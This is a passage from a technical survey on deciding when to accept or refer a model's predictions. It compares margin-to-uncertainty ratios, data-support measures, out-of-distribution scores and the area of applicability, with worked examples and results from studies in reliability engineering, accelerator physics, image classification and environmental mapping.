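*Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) explains that a small U can come from a mean near zero, a large standard deviation or both. In effect, the method sends such inputs to the simulation. Since g has no random noise here, its sign is the correct label, and the problem at A does not occur.

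The cutoff of 2 limits the chance of a wrong sign to 2.28% for each input. In their survey *Active learning for structural reliability*, Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021) call this rule extremely conservative because it keeps the simulations going until every input passes. Some later methods average over the population or let a small share of inputs stay below 2.

When failures are rare, however, the number of wrong signs has to be small compared with the number of failures. In a population of 10,000 with a true failure probability of 0.2%, only about 20 inputs fail, so ten wrong signs could halve the estimate. Yeh's stopping rule therefore adds up Φ(−U) over the population, which gives the expected number of wrong signs, and requires the total to be at most 2% of the predicted failures in two consecutive rounds.

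The US nuclear weapons laboratories compare margins with uncertainties to certify warheads they can no longer test. This approach is called quantification of margins and uncertainties, and *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, by Goodwin and Juzaitis, presents it as a common framework for Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the laboratories estimate how close each critical factor is to the point of failure and how uncertain that estimate is. The margin should be "sufficiently larger" than the uncertainty.

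The ratio needed depends on how the laboratory defines uncertainty. If uncertainty means one standard deviation, a ratio of 2 gives a 2.3% chance of failure under a Gaussian. If it means a limit already set at two standard deviations, the same ratio gives 0.003%. The National Academies report that Lawrence Livermore's work with the method was leading to consistent definitions of uncertainty there. They also consider what they call "aboveground experiments" critical for validating the computer codes, since without tests of whole warheads the margins depend heavily on models.

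### Stable orbits in a particle accelerator

In *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction*, El-Bachir, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find the starting positions from which particles stay in orbit in the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists usually find this stable region by simulating many particles over many revolutions, which takes a lot of computing time. The chaotic zone between the stable region and the region where particles are quickly lost counts as unstable in this study.

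The training set contained 1,065,273 simulated particles, each described by 157 features such as starting position, machine settings and magnet errors. The classifier was a version of SNGP that also learns how noisy its scores are and sets most of its own hyperparameters during training. For each particle, the system samples 2,048 sets of scores from the fitted distribution, converts them to probabilities and uses the variance of these probabilities as the measure of uncertainty.

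This variance is closely related to the ratio. It is large when the sampled gaps lie far from zero on both sides, which requires a large σ and a small |μ|/σ. Its largest possible value is 0.25, and with the standard deviations in the worked example it is about 0.0004 at B and 0.19 at C.

On 131,593 test particles, the SNGP classifier was 96.8% accurate, compared with 97.0% for DDU and 96.1% for Monte Carlo dropout. Their expected calibration errors were also similar, at 0.019, 0.016 and 0.020 respectively. An ensemble would have needed too much computation. Of the particles that the SNGP classifier called stable, 3.6% were unstable.

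The methods differed more when El-Bachir and colleagues mapped the uncertainty for three configurations of the accelerator. The SNGP classifier was uncertain mainly along the edge of the stable region. Dropout was also uncertain along the edge it predicted, but that edge was in the wrong place. DDU was highly uncertain inside the stable region in two configurations and in the unstable region in the third.

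El-Bachir and colleagues regard DDU's maps as a failure because they expect uncertainty to be highest at the boundary, but DDU measures the density of training features, which need not be lowest there. The maps therefore show that the SNGP variance can outline a plausible region to hand back to the simulation, but not whether it detects inputs far from the training data. The researchers also report no selective risk for any cutoff on the variance, and they trained each model only once.

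### Safe learning with a bound for each input

Baumann and Schön (2024), in *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, studied a machine that learns by trial and error but must avoid failures while it learns. Their test case was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm keeps upright. The pole may carry one of two weights, and control settings that are safe with one weight may let it fall with another. A classifier estimates from a photograph which weight is present.

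For each weight c and photograph y, the method computes an estimated probability p(y) and a bound Δ(y). With high probability, the true value is within Δ(y) of the estimate. The system accepts the classification only if

p(y) − Δ(y) > p_safe

where p_safe is a chosen threshold. Otherwise it runs an experiment, moving the pendulum with settings known to be safe for every weight and comparing the motion with earlier recordings.

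Apart from a term for wrongly identified weights in the training data, Δ(y) equals κρ(y), where ρ(y) has the same formula as the posterior standard deviation of a Gaussian process and κ is the same for every photograph. If we ignore that term, the system accepts when (p(y) − p_safe)/ρ(y) > κ. The left side is again a ratio of margin to uncertainty, with the margin measured from p_safe.

The factor κ has one part for noise in the labels and another, √Γ, for how strongly the true probability can vary between inputs. Baumann and Schön set Γ to 2. With a kernel whose prior variance is 1, ρ approaches 1 far from the data, so Δ is at least 1.41 there. That is wider than the range of possible probabilities, so an input like C could never pass.

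In the experiment on a real pendulum, the pole never fell. The bounds were at first too wide to accept any classification, but with all 312 photographs the system could identify one of the weights with more than 70% confidence. In a simulation with 1,000 trials and p_safe at 0.8, a learner that ignored the weights dropped the pole 55 times, while the new method never did. A version that ran the identifying experiment before every trial also had no failures, so the classifier helped by saving time.

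Baumann and Schön also tested the bounds on ten photographs of German traffic signs, each of a different type. After 1,000 training images, the lower bound on the probability barely reached 50% even for the clearest sign. After 10,000, the classifier could confidently identify three of the ten, all correctly. With handwritten digits, 10,000 training images were enough for confident decisions on some examples, such as a zero, a one and a seven, but not on many others. A bound on the average error over all inputs would have been too loose to justify accepting any of the digits.

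These guarantees depend on Γ, which the data do not determine. Baumann and Schön estimated Γ as 2 for a simple function of one variable and used the same value for the images. The bound's term for label noise should probably be twice as large. It uses 1/4 as the scale of the noise in one label, but 1/4 is the variance of a fair coin flip, and the standard deviation is 1/2.

### When the ratio misleads

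The standard deviation comes from the same assumptions as the mean. The linear classifier's Laplace approximation allows only straight boundaries. At C, it gives a ratio of 2.6 and a 0.5% chance that the sign is wrong, but if the flipped rule is true, the sign is wrong.

Even a designer who includes the flipped rule can get a misleading ratio. Suppose she gives it a probability of 1%. The gap at C is then 4.5 with probability 0.99 and −4.5 with probability 0.01, so its mean is 4.41 and its standard deviation is 0.90. The ratio is 4.9. The Gaussian formula then gives about a 4 in 10 million chance that the sign is wrong, but the actual chance is 1 in 100. Without the Gaussian assumption, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the chance is at most 1/(1 + r²) for a ratio r. At the usual cutoff of 2, this limit is 20%, compared with 2.3% under the Gaussian formula.

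Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026), in *AK-MCS-C2*, found that the usual active-learning Kriging method stopped too early on a function of two variables with many separate failure regions. Over 50 repetitions with a population of 10,000 inputs, it stopped after a median of 409 simulations and estimated a failure probability of 5.4%, about a quarter below the true value of 7.3%. The standard deviation had shrunk around the regions already found, so the ratio U passed the cutoff everywhere even though the method had missed whole failure regions. On a six-variable oscillator with a single connected boundary, the same method came within 1.7% of the true value.

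The choice of simulations contributed to the error. Another rule, which used the same kind of Gaussian process but a different criterion for selecting inputs and stopping, came within 0.7% of the true value after 564 simulations. Jaber and colleagues also tried replacing the Gaussian intervals with conformal ones, whose width depends on the model's errors on simulated points left out of the fit. Two versions of this method came within 0.6%. However, conformal guarantees assume that the points are exchangeable, and a method that chooses its own simulations breaks this assumption. On two other test functions, one version's intervals contained the true value only 74% and 75% of the time, below the 80% that its theorem guarantees for exchangeable data.

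Yeh measured how often runs with such errors meet a stopping rule. The tests used systems that fail if any one of four components fails, which gives four separate failure regions. In 198 of 1,660 runs, the estimated probability of at least one region was less than half its true value, and the estimated total failure probability was also too low. Of these runs, 181 never met the stopping rule based on Φ(−U) and used up their simulation budget. The other 17 met it with estimates of the total that were 11% to 62% too low. They made up 3.5% of all the runs that met the rule.

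Yeh could identify the missed regions only because the test problems had known answers. For real systems, Yeh suggests checking whether the simulated points cover the input space or running the simulation on an independent sample, but does not test either safeguard.

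## Combining margin and data support in one acceptance rule

Both numbers in the ratio of margin to uncertainty come from the same model, so one wrong assumption can distort both. A system can instead measure data support separately and use it alongside the margin. Knowing which of the two is low also helps in deciding how to handle a case.

### Four cases and four actions

The table sorts inputs by margin and data support. None of the four named inputs has both a small margin and poor support, so the table includes the point (0.1, 12) as an example of that case.

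| | Good support | Poor support |
|---|---|---|
| Large margin | B: accept | C and D: collect training data |
| Small margin | A: seek more information on the case | (0.1, 12): refer |

The classes overlap at A, so more training examples would not help, but another measurement of the same case may. For example, a doctor with an ambiguous scan might order a blood test.

The classifier's rule is untested at C and D, and a labelled example from the region would test it. Collecting labelled examples takes time, so the system has to refer C and D to a person in the meantime. If it stores the person's answers as labels, each referral also adds a training example in a region that had none.

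The point at (0.1, 12) is close to the decision boundary and has little training data nearby. Even after someone collects more data there, the classes may turn out to overlap, so the system should refer the case.

### Two thresholds

The simplest combined rule accepts a prediction only if the margin and the data support each pass a threshold. In the example, Chow's rule with a referral cost of 0.05 requires a distance of at least 0.98 from the boundary. A circle of radius 3.03 around a class centre contains 99% of that class. If the system also requires an input to lie within one of these circles, it accepts its prediction for B and withholds those for A, C and D.

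For inputs from the two clouds, the second threshold refers only about 0.8% of the predictions that pass the first, and selective risk stays at 0.9%. Most errors that remain after the margin test are points of one class inside the other class's cloud, where support is good, so a support test cannot find them.

Tuning both thresholds also takes more calibration data. Trying 21 values for each threshold gives 441 rules. Certifying a 5% error rate then takes 178 accepted examples with no errors, compared with 118 for the 21 rules from tuning one threshold.

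*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that, under three definitions of the best rule, the ideal score is a weighted sum of r(x), the classifier's probability of error on familiar data, and g(x), the ratio of the density of foreign inputs to the density of familiar ones. A rule with two separate thresholds is therefore not the best possible.

A cost comparison shows where the sum comes from. Suppose a share π of inputs is foreign, any accepted prediction on a foreign input is an error with a cost of 1, and referring a foreign input costs nothing. Referring a familiar input costs c. Accepting is then at least as cheap as referring when

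r(x) + (π / (1 − π)) g(x) ≤ c

In the example, suppose c is 0.05, 1% of inputs are foreign, and the foreign inputs are spread evenly over a square 30 units wide that contains both clouds.

| Input | Probability of error | Foreign term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.047 | 0.0002 | 0.048 | Accept |
| (2, 3) | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.017 | Accept |
| (1, 3) | 0.047 | 0.014 | 0.061 | Refer |

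Separate thresholds on margin and density cannot produce these three decisions. The point (1, 3) has the same margin as (1, 0) and a slightly higher density than (2, 3), so any pair of thresholds that accepts (1, 0) and (2, 3) also accepts (1, 3). Under the weighted sum, an input with weaker support needs a larger margin to be accepted.

To compute the weighted sum, the designer has to guess the density of foreign inputs. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) avoids modelling each kind of foreign input by comparing the density of correctly classified inputs with the density of misclassified ones. But estimating the density of misclassified inputs requires examples of them, and an ordinary calibration set has none near C.

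### Comparing distances to the classes

The Trust Score replaces the classifier's own margin with a comparison of distances to the training data. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compute it in two steps. They first remove from each class the share α of training examples with the lowest density, judged by the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, since these may be outliers. For a new input, the score is then

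distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

where each distance runs to the closest remaining example. A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. In the example, removing the sparsest 10% of each class gives roughly these values:

| Input | Distance to red | Distance to blue | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.9 | about 15 |
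| C | 9.9 | 10.2 | 1.04 |
| D | 8.4 | 11.4 | 1.4 |

A cutoff of 2 would accept only B. Far from the data, the distances to both classes are large and similar, so their ratio approaches 1. The score is therefore low at D, where softmax confidence is highest. But A and C have nearly the same score, so it can't be used to decide whether to take another measurement or collect training data.

The ratio can also be large at an input with poor support. If the blue cloud were centred at (−30, 0), D would be about 8 units from the nearest red point and 40 from the nearest blue one. The ratio at D would then be about 5, even though D would be no closer to any training example than it is now.

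Jiang and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a sufficiently high score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a sufficiently low score means that it disagrees. A prediction that agrees with the best classifier can still be wrong, because even that classifier makes errors where classes overlap. The theorem also assumes that an input clearly closer to one class is more likely to belong to it. This inductive bias could fail at D, as the wider blue cloud described earlier shows.

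In tests on five small datasets with three types of classifier, the Trust Score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the advantage shrank as Jiang and colleagues trained the network longer and its accuracy rose. On larger image collections, the score gave little or no improvement, and they describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. Computing the distances at different layers of the network made little difference. *Know When to Abstain* also describes the score as ineffective on high-dimensional images.

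### Justifying a prediction by its neighbours

Another approach distinguishes overlap from scarcity by looking at the labels of nearby training examples. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (Virani, Iyer and Yang, 2020) bases this approach on the philosophical theory that knowledge is justified true belief. The classifier's output serves as the belief, and the training examples near the input provide the justification.

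The method collects the labels of all training examples within a distance ε of the input, usually at two or more layers of the network, and pools them. It then assigns the input to one of three regions:

- **Trust:** every neighbour has the predicted label.
- **Confusion:** some neighbours have the predicted label and others do not. The case needs more information.
- **Extrapolation:** there are no neighbours at one of the layers, or none of them has the predicted label. The input may be new to the classifier.

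The last region therefore also includes inputs whose neighbours all contradict the classifier. Those neighbours are evidence of a likely error, so a system should treat these inputs differently from inputs with no neighbours.

With ε = 0.25, A falls in the region of confusion, and C and D fall in the region of extrapolation. B is in the region of trust for about 83% of random training sets. In the rest, at least one blue point lies within 0.25 of B, which puts B in the region of confusion. With ε = 0.5, the chance that B is trusted falls to 43%, and with ε = 1 it is below 1%. As ε grows, the share of inputs labelled as extrapolation can only fall, and the share labelled as confusion can only rise. Virani and colleagues choose the ε that puts the most validation inputs in the region of trust.

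They compared this rule with a threshold on softmax confidence, tuned to accept a similar share of ordinary inputs. The table shows results for predicting power grid stability and recognising handwritten digits. Each cell gives the share of predictions accepted, then the accuracy of those accepted.

| Test data | Softmax threshold | Neighbours within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid, ordinary | 66%, 99.5% | 62%, 99.2% |
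| Power grid, large noise | 93%, 43% | 0.1%, 75% |
| Digits, ordinary | 62%, 99.8% | 59%, 99.7% |
| Digits, adversarial changes | 85%, 2.6% | 0.0%, none correct |

On ordinary data, the neighbour rule gave no advantage. Under large noise and adversarial changes, the softmax threshold accepted most inputs even though the classifier was usually wrong, while the neighbour rule accepted almost none. Using a fixed number of nearest neighbours instead of a fixed distance gave much weaker protection, accepting 78% of the noisy power-grid inputs, because any input has nearest neighbours, however far away they are.

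The method searches the training set for every prediction, which takes a lot of computation at the wide early layers of large image networks. It also assumes that nearby inputs have similar meanings. Virani and colleagues consider this their most important unsolved problem, because distances between raw inputs or early features often do not match similarity of meaning.

### Adding an "unknown" class

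All these rules apply a hard threshold to support, so they treat an input just inside it as fully familiar and one just outside as fully foreign. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) identify three faults in the standard procedure, which refers an input when its epistemic uncertainty u(x) exceeds a threshold and otherwise ignores u(x). The procedure can refer unusual inputs that are easy to classify, it treats every referral as completely certain, and it cannot correct a badly scaled measure of uncertainty.

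Their method adds an "unknown" class to the classifier:

1. Compute u(x) for a validation set from the training source.
2. Relabel the 5% of validation inputs with the highest u(x) as "unknown".
3. Fit a curve τ that turns u(x) into a score for the unknown class, so that the classifier predicts the new labels as well as possible.
4. Apply the softmax to the ordinary class scores and τ(u(x)) together. Refer the input if the unknown class has the highest probability.

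In the example, splitting the score gap evenly between the classes gives red a score of 2.25 and blue a score of −2.25 at B and C. Suppose the fitted curve gives the unknown class a score of −2 at A and B and 5 at C and D.

| Input | Red | Blue | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.538 | 0.399 | 0.063 |
| B | 0.975 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| C | 0.060 | 0.001 | 0.939 |
| D | almost exactly 1 | almost 0 | 0.000002 |

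The three probabilities separate overlap at A from lack of support at C, which a single confidence figure cannot do. But the method accepts D, because D's red score of 18 is far above 5. A separate support threshold would have referred it. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call the region where uncertainty is high but the class scores are even higher the "Dunning-Kruger" region. They note that, for a two-class linear classifier, this region stays limited in size if the uncertainty measure grows faster than the class scores. Validation inputs from the two clouds cannot be used to check whether τ grows fast enough at D.

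The method was tested on ImageNet with four uncertainty measures. The table gives error rates for one of them, the distance to nearest neighbours. For images from classes the classifier was not trained on, the only correct answer is "unknown".

| Test images | Separate threshold | Unified calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 27.4% | 27.1% |
| Corrupted, familiar classes | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Near foreign classes (NINCO) | 73.3% | 68.2% |
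| Far foreign classes (iNaturalist) | 58.5% | 51.1% |

The method helped with images from classes not seen in training, made little difference on familiar images and did slightly worse on corrupted ones. A noisy image of a known class still has a correct label, so answering "unknown" counts as an error. The choice of uncertainty measure mattered far more than how it was combined with the classifier. On iNaturalist, the error rate with a separate threshold ranged from 15.9% to 58.5% across the four measures.

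### Letting support scale the class scores

The problem at D disappears if support multiplies the class scores instead of being weighed against them. *Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2023) estimates the density of the training data in a network's feature space, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies every class score by the result before the softmax. Far from the data, this factor approaches 0, so the scores become equal and every class gets the same probability. In the example, the confidence would be 0.5 at both C and D.

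The factor can also fall too quickly. If it were the density divided by its highest value, it would be only about 0.14 at (1.5, 2), even though dozens of training examples lie within one unit of that point. This would shrink the score gap from 4.5 to 0.6 and lower the confidence from 0.989 to 0.65. Bui and Liu retrain the final layer with the factor in place, so the class scores can adjust to compensate.

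Similarity-distance-magnitude (SDM) activations use two measures of support. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, replaces the softmax probability of class i with

(2 + q)^(d·zᵢ) / Σ (2 + q)^(d·z_c)

where the sum runs over all classes c. The formula has three ingredients:

- The magnitude z_c is the ordinary score of class c.
- The similarity q counts how many of the nearest training examples, starting from the closest, have the predicted label and received a correct prediction themselves. The count stops at the first example that fails.
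- The distance factor d compares the distance to the nearest training example with the same distances for calibration examples. It is near 1 when the input is closer than almost all of them and 0 when it is farther than any of them. The calculation is done for each true class, and the lowest value counts.

The formula is the ordinary softmax when q = e − 2 and d = 1. At A, if q is 2, d is 0.5 and the score gap is the original 0.3, the confidence is 1/(1 + 4^(−0.15)), or 0.55. At B, if q is 50 and d is 0.5, the confidence is 0.9999. At C and D, d is 0, so the confidence is exactly 0.5 however large the score gap is.

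The confidence at B is higher than the true probability of 0.989, so applying the formula to existing scores does not guarantee calibrated probabilities. Schmaltz trains a small network on a language model's internal features using this formula, and recomputes q and d after every pass through the data. The system then searches for a "high-reliability region", where both the confidence and a combined measure based on q exceed thresholds set on calibration data. If it finds no such region, it accepts no predictions.

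Schmaltz tested the method with two older open models, Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral 8x7B, and aimed for 95% accuracy among accepted predictions. The small network learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative and short statements as true or false. Schmaltz also tested the review classifier on social media posts, and took the test statements from a different source than the training statements. The table gives the share accepted and the accuracy among accepted predictions for Phi-3.5-mini.

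| Test data | Softmax, original model | Softmax, small network | High-reliability region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 98%, 93% | 84%, 99% | 68%, 99% |
| Social media posts | 96%, 78% | about 10%, 85% | under 2%, 100% |
| Statements | 97%, 84% | 41%, 87% | 12%, 100% |

On film reviews, the extra information reduced coverage without improving accuracy over the small network with a softmax. On the other two tests, only the high-reliability region met the 95% target, and only by accepting very little. It accepted 12% of the statements, about 30, and all were classified correctly. With so few, the true error rate could still be about 10% under the Clopper–Pearson bound. All the accepted statements were true, so the test doesn't show how reliably the system can call a statement false. With Mixtral, the search found no region for the statements at 95%, and the system accepted none.

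### How much a second score adds

Most of these comparisons tested one measure of support at a time. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) paired softmax confidence with each of 18 other scores, using a separate threshold for each score. The test sets mixed familiar and unfamiliar images. The goal was to accept familiar images the network classified correctly and refer all others.

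They measured success with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of familiar images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. The table shows F1 as a percentage for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and for the transformer DeiT-B on ImageNet.

| Foreign images | Confidence alone | With the best second score |
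|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 67.42 | 67.67 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 57.03 | 59.16 |
| ImageNet, near | 70.55 | 70.70 |
| ImageNet, far | 79.05 | 79.60 |

The second score hardly changed the result for images similar to the training data. For far images, it helped somewhat on CIFAR-100 but only a little on ImageNet. The training method that Li and colleagues propose helped more. With it, confidence alone reached 70.67 on near images and 61.35 on far ones for CIFAR-100.

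The gain was larger with DINOv3, a newer and more accurate ImageNet network. Adding the best second score raised its F1 from 75.42 to 76.82 on near images and from 84.38 to 85.33 on far ones. The gain also looks larger when selective risk is averaged over all levels of coverage, with accepted foreign images counted as errors. For DeiT-B and far images, adding the Mahalanobis distance lowered this average from 0.098 to 0.077.

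In these comparisons, two thresholds beat one partly because of how the metrics are computed. The reported F1 is the highest that any pair of thresholds reaches on the test data. One of the pairs searched has a second threshold so low that every input passes it, which is the same as using confidence alone. Adding the second score therefore can't worsen the result, even if that score is pure noise. The same is true of the averaged risk, which uses the best pair at each level of coverage.

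Li and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They chose the thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 images, then applied them to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with handwritten digits. The second score was ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values before scoring an image.

| Rule | F1, thresholds set beforehand | F1, best thresholds for the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
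| Second score alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Combining the two scores was still better than using either alone, by 1.1 points over the second score and 1.6 over confidence. Choosing the thresholds without knowing the test data lowered the combined rule's performance by 5.9 points, much more than combining the scores had gained. The best confidence threshold was 0.93 on the validation mixture and 0.37 on the test mixture. Once the second score could remove most of the digits, a strict confidence threshold mainly rejected correct predictions. This is a single test with one pair of scores, so the size of the gain could easily differ elsewhere.

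### When adding a distance makes things worse

Adding a second score can make an acceptance rule worse if the scores are combined badly and the designer has no test data to tune the combination on. In the ShiftGuard experiment from November 2026, Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured how well several scores separated the model's errors from its correct predictions. One score was the distance from an image's features to the centre of its predicted class, with each feature standardised. A logistic regression, fitted on 1,000 labelled images, combined this distance with softmax confidence and entropy.

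| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors in the most trusted 50% of test images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and entropy | 0.9235 | 8 |
| Distance alone | 0.8224 | 48 |
| All three | 0.8814 | 34 |

The distance carried some information about errors, but adding it lowered the AUROC by 0.042. The harm was greatest among the most trusted predictions. At 90% coverage, the two combinations made almost the same number of errors, 282 and 286.

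Worse ranking also made certification harder. At a 5% error limit, 250 calibration images were enough to certify a rule using confidence and entropy, with 71% coverage, but not a rule that also used distance. With 1,000 calibration images, coverage was 85% without distance and 81% with it.

The logistic regression could have matched the better result by giving the distance no weight, so the loss comes from how the method combined the scores as well as from the weakness of the distance. Gogulapati suggests that logistic regression may be a poor choice because it fits probabilities rather than rankings. Most correct predictions have confidences very close to 1, so even a little noise from the distance can reorder them. He did not test this explanation or two others: that the distance mostly repeats what confidence already measures, and that a better distance would have helped.

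The experiment used one training run, one dataset and one network design. The distance ignores correlations between features and assumes one cluster per class. All test images came from the familiar source, so the result does not show whether the distance would help with shifted inputs.

Shin and Kim, whose combined score matched or beat confidence in nearly all the comparisons described earlier, reduce the overlap between the two signals. They argue that ordinary feature distances mostly measure how well an input fits its class, which confidence already reflects. They therefore remove the directions in which features vary most and measure nearest-neighbour distances in what remains. They convert these distances to percentiles and use familiar validation data to choose a single weight for combining them with confidence. The weight can be near zero if the distance does not help, and in the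 worst comparison the AUROC fell by only 0.0002.

### When a support check is worth its cost

A cost calculation helps to explain why these results differ. Consider only inputs that pass the margin threshold, and suppose a share π of them is foreign. The support check flags a share s of the foreign inputs and a share f of the familiar ones. Without the check, the system would make errors on a share e of the flagged foreign inputs and a share r of the flagged familiar ones. If an error costs 1 and every referral costs c, adding the check saves, on average per input,

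πs(e − c) − (1 − π)f(c − r)

In the example, the check flags all inputs like C and D and about 0.8% of familiar ones, so with c = 0.05 the second term is at most 0.0004. If half of the predictions on foreign inputs are wrong, the check lowers the expected loss once more than about one input in 1,100 is foreign. But if the straight rule holds at C, e there is only 0.011, which is less than c, so referring inputs like C raises the expected loss.

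ShiftGuard had no foreign inputs, so π was zero. In that case, a support check can help only if the familiar inputs that pass the margin test but are flagged by the support check have an error rate above c. Their error rate is not above c in the running example, and in Gogulapati's experiment the distance predicted errors less well than confidence did. By contrast, π was close to 1 in the large-noise tests by Virani and colleagues, where there were many errors and the inputs were far from the training data.

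Near foreign images are harder to detect because their features resemble those of familiar images, which keeps s low. A threshold that flags many of them also flags many familiar ones. The wines matched for distance posed the same problem. In the skin-lesion audit, a distance threshold would typically flag a smaller share of the foreign images than of the familiar ones. Corrupted images of known classes are different because the classifier may still be right about them, and e can be low even when s is high.

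A calibration set from the training source is enough to estimate f and r. The other three quantities depend on which foreign inputs the system will receive, so the designer has to collect examples of those inputs or make assumptions about them.

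## Trusted regions in environmental mapping and materials science

Many models in environmental and materials science predict a quantity instead of a class, such as the number of plant species at a site or the strength of a steel. These models have no decision boundary, so researchers have to define the trusted region by data support alone.

Error bars are not a reliable substitute for measuring distance from the training data. Random forests, which are popular in both fields, average the predictions of many decision trees, and researchers often use the spread among the trees as an error bar. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, show that this error bar stays the same width however far an input lies beyond the last training point, because each tree predicts a constant value there.

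### The area of applicability

To make an environmental map, researchers take measurements at field sites and train a model to predict them from variables known everywhere, such as temperature and rainfall. They then apply the model to every pixel. Field sites often lie in a few well-studied regions. Meyer and Pebesma mention a global map of soil nematodes (small worms) that includes predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although no training data came from either region.

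A distant place can still have a familiar climate, so Meyer and Pebesma measure the distance between environmental conditions instead of the distance on the map:

1. Standardise each variable and multiply it by its importance in the trained model. For a random forest, importance is the rise in error when someone shuffles that variable's values.
2. Find the distance from the new location to the nearest training point in this weighted space.
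3. Divide this distance by the average distance between pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.

In their illustration, the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average distance between training points is 2.29, so the index is 2.46/2.29 = 1.07. An index of 0 means some training point has the same conditions as the location. An index above 1 means the location is farther from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

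The cutoff comes from cross-validation, in which researchers divide the training data into groups called folds. They hold out each fold in turn, train on the rest and measure the error on the held-out points. Meyer and Pebesma also compute the index for every training point, using its distance to the nearest point in a different fold. These values show how far each point was from the model's training data when it was held out. Locations with an index no higher than the 95th percentile of these values form the area of applicability, where the average error should be close to the cross-validation error.

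This cutoff comes from simulations. Meyer and Pebesma created 972 mapping tasks in Europe by calculating an artificial quantity from real climate data, so they knew its true value everywhere. For each task, they trained a random forest on between 25 and 100 random sites and measured its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error). With the 95th percentile as the cutoff, the true error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average.

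In one task, the model was trained on 50 sites to predict a quantity that ranged from 0 to 1. The cross-validation error was 0.08, close to the true error of 0.07 inside the area. The true error was 0.38 outside the area, which included parts of the Alps and Norway's west coast. Across the map, the index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error, which fell to 0.62 without the importance weights. The spread among the predictions of the model's trees followed a very different pattern from the errors.

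Importance weights, like Gu and Easwaran's box scores, can hide a gap in the data, such as the one at C. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that the weighting has no formal statistical justification. They also note that taking the logarithm of a variable leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can change the area greatly.

### How the folds change the area

The choice of folds affects both the expected error and the size of the area. Meyer and Pebesma repeated the last task with 500 training sites, ten around each of 50 locations. With random folds, nearly every held-out site had close neighbours in the training data. Holding out whole clusters made the test harder and the area considerably larger.

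| Folds | Cross-validation error | True error inside the area |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Whole clusters | 0.039 | 0.043 |

Each error estimate is roughly right for its own area. A designer can therefore choose a small area with a low error or a larger one with a higher error, but the low error does not apply to the larger area.

In *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) recommend cross-validation folds that resemble the prediction task. Their software groups sites into folds so that the distances between held-out and training sites match those between the map's pixels and the training sites. On a map of plant species in South America, random folds gave much better scores than matched folds, but only because the held-out sites were so close to the training sites.

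The default cutoff has changed since 2020. It is now the highest index among the training points after removing outliers, defined as values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile, according to *Estimation of local training data point densities to support the assessment* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025). *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) uses this rule to map where its forest model applies in the Carpathian Mountains beyond the area it was built for.

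### Evidence from other studies

*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) also reports that cross-validation results match a map's true accuracy better when the map excludes locations outside the area of applicability.

The index is a weaker guide to individual errors on real data. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) estimates trade at ports from satellite images and tests the index by randomly splitting a set of US ports in half 60 times. Ports with a higher index had larger errors in 56 of the 60 splits, but the average rank correlation was only 0.25. Meyer and Pebesma expected a weaker relationship on real data, where many errors occur because the variables do not contain enough information. The quantity they simulated depended entirely on the climate variables, so most errors came from gaps in the data.

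The study then applied the model to 35 Russian ports, and none had a higher index than the most unusual US port. Being inside the area means only that errors should be about as large as those already measured. The typical error at a US port was a factor of 2.9, so the estimates for the Russian ports are still imprecise.

### Counting the training points nearby

The index depends only on the nearest training point, so one isolated point has the same effect as a dense group. Schumacher and colleagues therefore count the training points within the cutoff distance of the new location, measured on the same scale as the index. They call this count the local point density, which is 0 outside the area of applicability and at least 1 inside.

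They tested the count on another simulated map of Europe, using 100 random sites in one version and ten clusters of ten sites in the other.

| | Random sites | Clustered sites |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.411 | 0.771 |
| Share of the map inside the area | 90% | More than 96% |
| Average count | 18 | 31 |
| Cross-validation error | 0.054 | 0.105 |
| True error, whole map | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| True error inside the area | 0.044 | 0.078 |

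These figures imply that the true error outside the area was about 0.3 for the random sites and 0.4 for the clustered ones. Inside the area, the error fell as the number of similar training points rose, from above the cross-validation error at locations with few such points to well below it at locations with many.

The clustered sites gave a larger trusted area and higher neighbour counts, but the error inside that area was almost twice as large. The cutoff for these sites was nearly twice as high, so the method counted points as neighbours even when they were less similar. The count can therefore rank locations within one map, but a count of 30 on one map may be weaker evidence of a reliable prediction than a count of 15 on another.

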